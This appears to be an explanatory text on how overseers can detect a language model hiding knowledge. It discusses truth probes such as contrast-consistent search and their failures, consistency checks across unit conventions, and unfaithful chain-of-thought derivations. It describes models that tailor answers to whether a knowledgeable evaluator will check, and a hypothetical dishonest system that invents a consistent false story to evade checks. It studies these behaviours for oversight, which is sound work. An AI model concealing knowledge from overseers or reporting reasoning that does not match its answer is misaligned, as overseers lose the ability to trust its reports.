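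To look for concealment, the overseer can ask the model whether the electron really follows a circle. A model that was teaching should say that the circle is a simplification, even to a pupil who believes in it. A model that simulates its evaluator would confirm the circle to someone who seems to believe in it and deny it to someone who seems to know better. However, a model also agrees with a mistaken person when it takes their words as a cue that the question is about Bohr's model, so the question must say plainly that it concerns real atoms.

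The overseer could also announce that a physicist will check the answer. A model that conceals things only from people who cannot notice should then switch to the advanced account. But an honest model might switch too, because the word "physicist" is a cue for advanced physics. A fair comparison would mention a physicist in both prompts, for example as the author of the worksheet, and change only whether anyone will check the answer. If the model's answers to those two prompts differed, that would be much better evidence of concealment than the simplified answer.

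### How truth probes work

An overseer might try to avoid these difficulties by reading the model's internal state. To train an ordinary truth probe, researchers collect statements that people have labelled true or false and record the model's state, h, for each one. They then fit

p = σ(θ·h + b)

where θ·h is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, b is a constant and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ and b until p matches the labels as well as possible. The labels come from people, so the probe may learn what people consider true. If every label about W follows the physicist's convention, the probe may learn to recognize statements that fit a physics textbook.

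Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They give the model each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". From each state they subtract the average state for that answer word, so that the probe cannot simply detect the word. They then train the probe to make the sum of two penalties as small as possible:

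consistency penalty = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence penalty = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The consistency penalty reflects the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the consistency penalty is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01 and the confidence penalty is 0.2² = 0.04. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would have a consistency penalty of 0 but a confidence penalty of 0.25.

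Across five models and ten question datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers, adjusted for any general preference for one answer, were 67.2% accurate, and a probe trained with labels was 83.7% accurate. Burns and colleagues also began prompts with wrongly answered questions. This lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. The wrong answers had little effect on the other models, so the evidence that CCS stays accurate when a prompt misleads the model comes from a single model.

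CCS rests on the idea that few features other than truth behave consistently under negation. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions can behave this way. For example, let f be 1 if a question comes from a physics book and 0 if it doesn't. A probe could assign probability f to "Yes" and 1 − f to "No". The consistency penalty is then [f − (1 − (1 − f))]² = 0. The confidence penalty is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. This probe gets the best possible score but contains no information about which answers are true.

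The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it does, using film reviews and the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The CCS probes were supposed to tell positive reviews from negative ones. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes had instead learned to identify perfectly which word had been added.

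In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added her randomly chosen opinion of each review. CCS and two other methods that use no labels predicted Alice's opinion rather than what the review said. For a model trained to follow instructions, the prompt had to repeat her opinion emphatically for the effect to be as clear. In another experiment, the prompt described only Alice's general attitude, not her opinion of each text, and almost half of the CCS probes still learned her view of the texts that attitude applied to.

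Alice's opinion resembles a textbook author's convention, since both determine which answer fits the surrounding text. A probe trained on mixed physics and chemistry problems could therefore learn what each author would accept rather than what is true. Labels reduce this risk only if the training examples include cases where the author's view and the truth differ. Even then, someone has to decide whether to label "W = +40 J" true or false.

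*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* reports a more encouraging result for models fine-tuned to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Probes, especially on the middle layers, usually recovered the right answer even when the model wrote the wrong one. A cue can therefore change a model's answer while information about the other answer remains readable in its internal states. The researchers knew which answers were errors because they had trained the models to make them. But with two correct conventions, a probe might recover both values of W, and the overseer would still have to work out which one answers the question.

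### Do truth probes work in a new context?

A probe is useful to an overseer only if it works on conversations unlike those it was trained on, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that it may not. Lampinen and colleagues found that a probe's scores for factual and false answers swapped as a conversation developed, but mainly for questions about that conversation's topic. They also tested CCS, which usually did worse than chance on questions about the topic of a long conversation and was unreliable even on general questions.

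When a probe's accuracy is below chance, the information is still there with its direction reversed, but that is little help to an overseer who doesn't know when the reversal happened. The overseer can add control questions with known answers and trust the probe while it gets them right, but these questions have to concern the topic of the conversation, where the overseer may know the fewest answers. Control questions about general science could have failed to reveal the problem in Lampinen's experiments, because the labelled probe continued to work fairly well on general science questions while it misread the ones about chakras.

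Related probes from 2025 generalized to search results in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* but mostly failed on code in a test by Bae and colleagues. In *Believe It or Not*, standard truth probes classified most implanted falsehoods as true. If the models had come to believe these falsehoods, the probes could have been reading their beliefs correctly, but such probes cannot warn an overseer about errors a model has learned.

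The dependence on context may arise because training does little to make a model separate truth from fit with the surrounding text. Lampinen and colleagues cite Ravfogel and colleagues, who argue from controlled experiments that an internal signal for truth can arise because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A signal learned this way would help a model continue a text in the same vein, but it would also change depending on which version the text had established.

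### Asking in two conventions

An overseer can run the translation test from the previous section without knowing the right answer or having access to the model's internal state. If the translated answers differ, at least one is wrong, for example because the model ignored a definition or mixed the two conventions.

Agreement is harder to interpret because the two answers may tend to be wrong together. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model is right 80% of the time in each convention. If its errors are independent and two wrong answers match one time in ten, both answers are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and they are wrong but matching with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.004. Matching answers are then correct 99.4% of the time (0.64/0.644). But if every error comes from a misunderstanding that affects both conventions equally, the answers always match and are correct only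 80% of the time.

Changing the convention exposes a model's errors about the convention but not its errors about the physical system. For example, a gas that expands into a vacuum does no work, because nothing resists it. A model that wrongly calculates that the gas does 40 J of work will answer +40 J to the physicist and −40 J to the chemist, and the two answers will agree once converted to the same convention.

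In the closest available evidence, errors are often shared across repeated samples and across models. Wu and Xiao found that many of DeepSeek V4 Flash's wrong answers recurred in all ten repeated samples. DeepSeek was also wrong on 78% of the questions about invented vocabulary that GPT-6 Astra got wrong. The figure would be 29% if their errors were unrelated, so a second model gives less protection than one might expect. Asking questions in two conventions might reveal some errors that repetition does not, but Wu and Xiao did not test this.

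Consistency also cannot establish honesty. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews 197 proposals for solving the diamond problem, some of which would penalize a system for inconsistent answers. The review describes how a dishonest system might avoid the penalty by inventing one course of events that fits the video and answering every question as if it had happened. Its answers would never contradict each other, but the diamond could still be gone. This is a hypothetical worst case, but it shows that a coherent account can be false.

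Even recognizing that two answers agree takes care. On QFT-Bench, the quantum field theory test, Liu and colleagues first used software to check whether each formula was equivalent to the reference answer. The software matched only 68% of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers, and a language model acting as judge then accepted the rest. Many formulas can be written in several equivalent ways, and some depend on conventions that the software could not reconcile. An overseer who compared answers symbol by symbol would have wrongly rejected nearly a third of them.

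### When the reasoning doesn't support the answer

Current models usually write out their reasoning, so an overseer can check whether it leads to the answer. Liu and colleagues did this for QFT-Bench. They called a response unfaithful if its final answer was correct but its derivation did not justify it, for example because two errors cancelled or the model replaced its own result with a remembered one. They excluded responses that showed too little working to assess. Averaged over 39 models, 7.2% of correct answers were unfaithful. The rate was roughly 20–40% for Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest ones.

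In one case, Llama 4 Maverick derived 28h² + 8h for an entry in a table of numbers, then used 8h² + 4h without explaining the change. The second expression and the final answer were both correct. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an expression that implied a constant value of 2, then wrote down the correct formula, which is not constant. It mentioned "careful sign tracking" but never showed it.

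Claude Opus 5 made these judgments. When three experts checked 60 responses, Opus 5 agreed with them on whether the answer was correct in 98% of cases, but on whether the reasoning was faithful in only 73%. Some of the disagreement may be about whether a response showed enough working to assess. Still, the 27% disagreement rate is nearly four times the 7.2% average that Liu and colleagues report, so that average is a rough estimate. The judge's mistakes alone are less likely to explain the large gap between the Llama models and the strongest ones.

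These cases resemble Kimi-K3's error, in which the model derived the requested charge and then rescaled it to the usual convention. In both, a familiar result seems to have replaced the derived one. The familiar result is correct only if the problem uses the standard convention, so an overseer who checks just the final answers to standard problems would miss the substitution. A simple test would be to change the stated convention and ask again, because an answer that follows from the derivation should change with it.

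Even when a derivation supports the answer, it is limited evidence of how the model reached that answer. The judge compared the written steps with the conclusion, and a model could write a valid derivation for an answer it had already retrieved from memory. For many purposes it is enough that a valid derivation shows the answer is right, but how the model found the answer matters when the overseer wants to know which version it will use next time.

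### What an overseer can do

Stating the convention in the question is the best-tested precaution. In Wu and Xiao's test, GPT-6 Astra almost always followed a stated definition, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash often did not. Even strong models sometimes return to a familiar convention after a long derivation, so the overseer should also ask for the definition of W along with its value and check that the two agree.

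If a document gives words a special meaning, the definition should come from that document. Wu and Xiao tested this on 180 questions about invented vocabulary, chosen so that matching words would not give away the answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 62% correctly without a definition, 91% with the source's definition and only 54% with its own explanation of the term. Definitions helped less with real contracts. Systems that search a contract for relevant passages may also miss the definition. In Wu and Xiao's experiments, the search returned it only 29–44% of the time, so someone has to check that the retrieved passages include it.

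A result from one context is not enough to judge a model, because many experiments have found that a model's answers or internal states change with the year, the field, the role or the earlier conversation. These experiments do not establish how many contexts are enough, but an overseer can at least test the contexts in which people will use the model, including long conversations on the topics that matter most.

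A small model can help an overseer choose which questions to test another model on. Wu and Xiao had the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 score 6,529 contract questions by how little probability it gave to the answer in the key. They sorted the questions into five groups by score and tested GPT-5.6 Terra on 300 from each. Its error rate rose from 1.0% in the lowest group to 52.3% in the highest. The top two groups contained 23% of the questions and an estimated 66% of the errors. The score requires an answer key, so it cannot flag a wrong answer to a new question. A language model also wrote most of the keys, and people have checked only a few of them.
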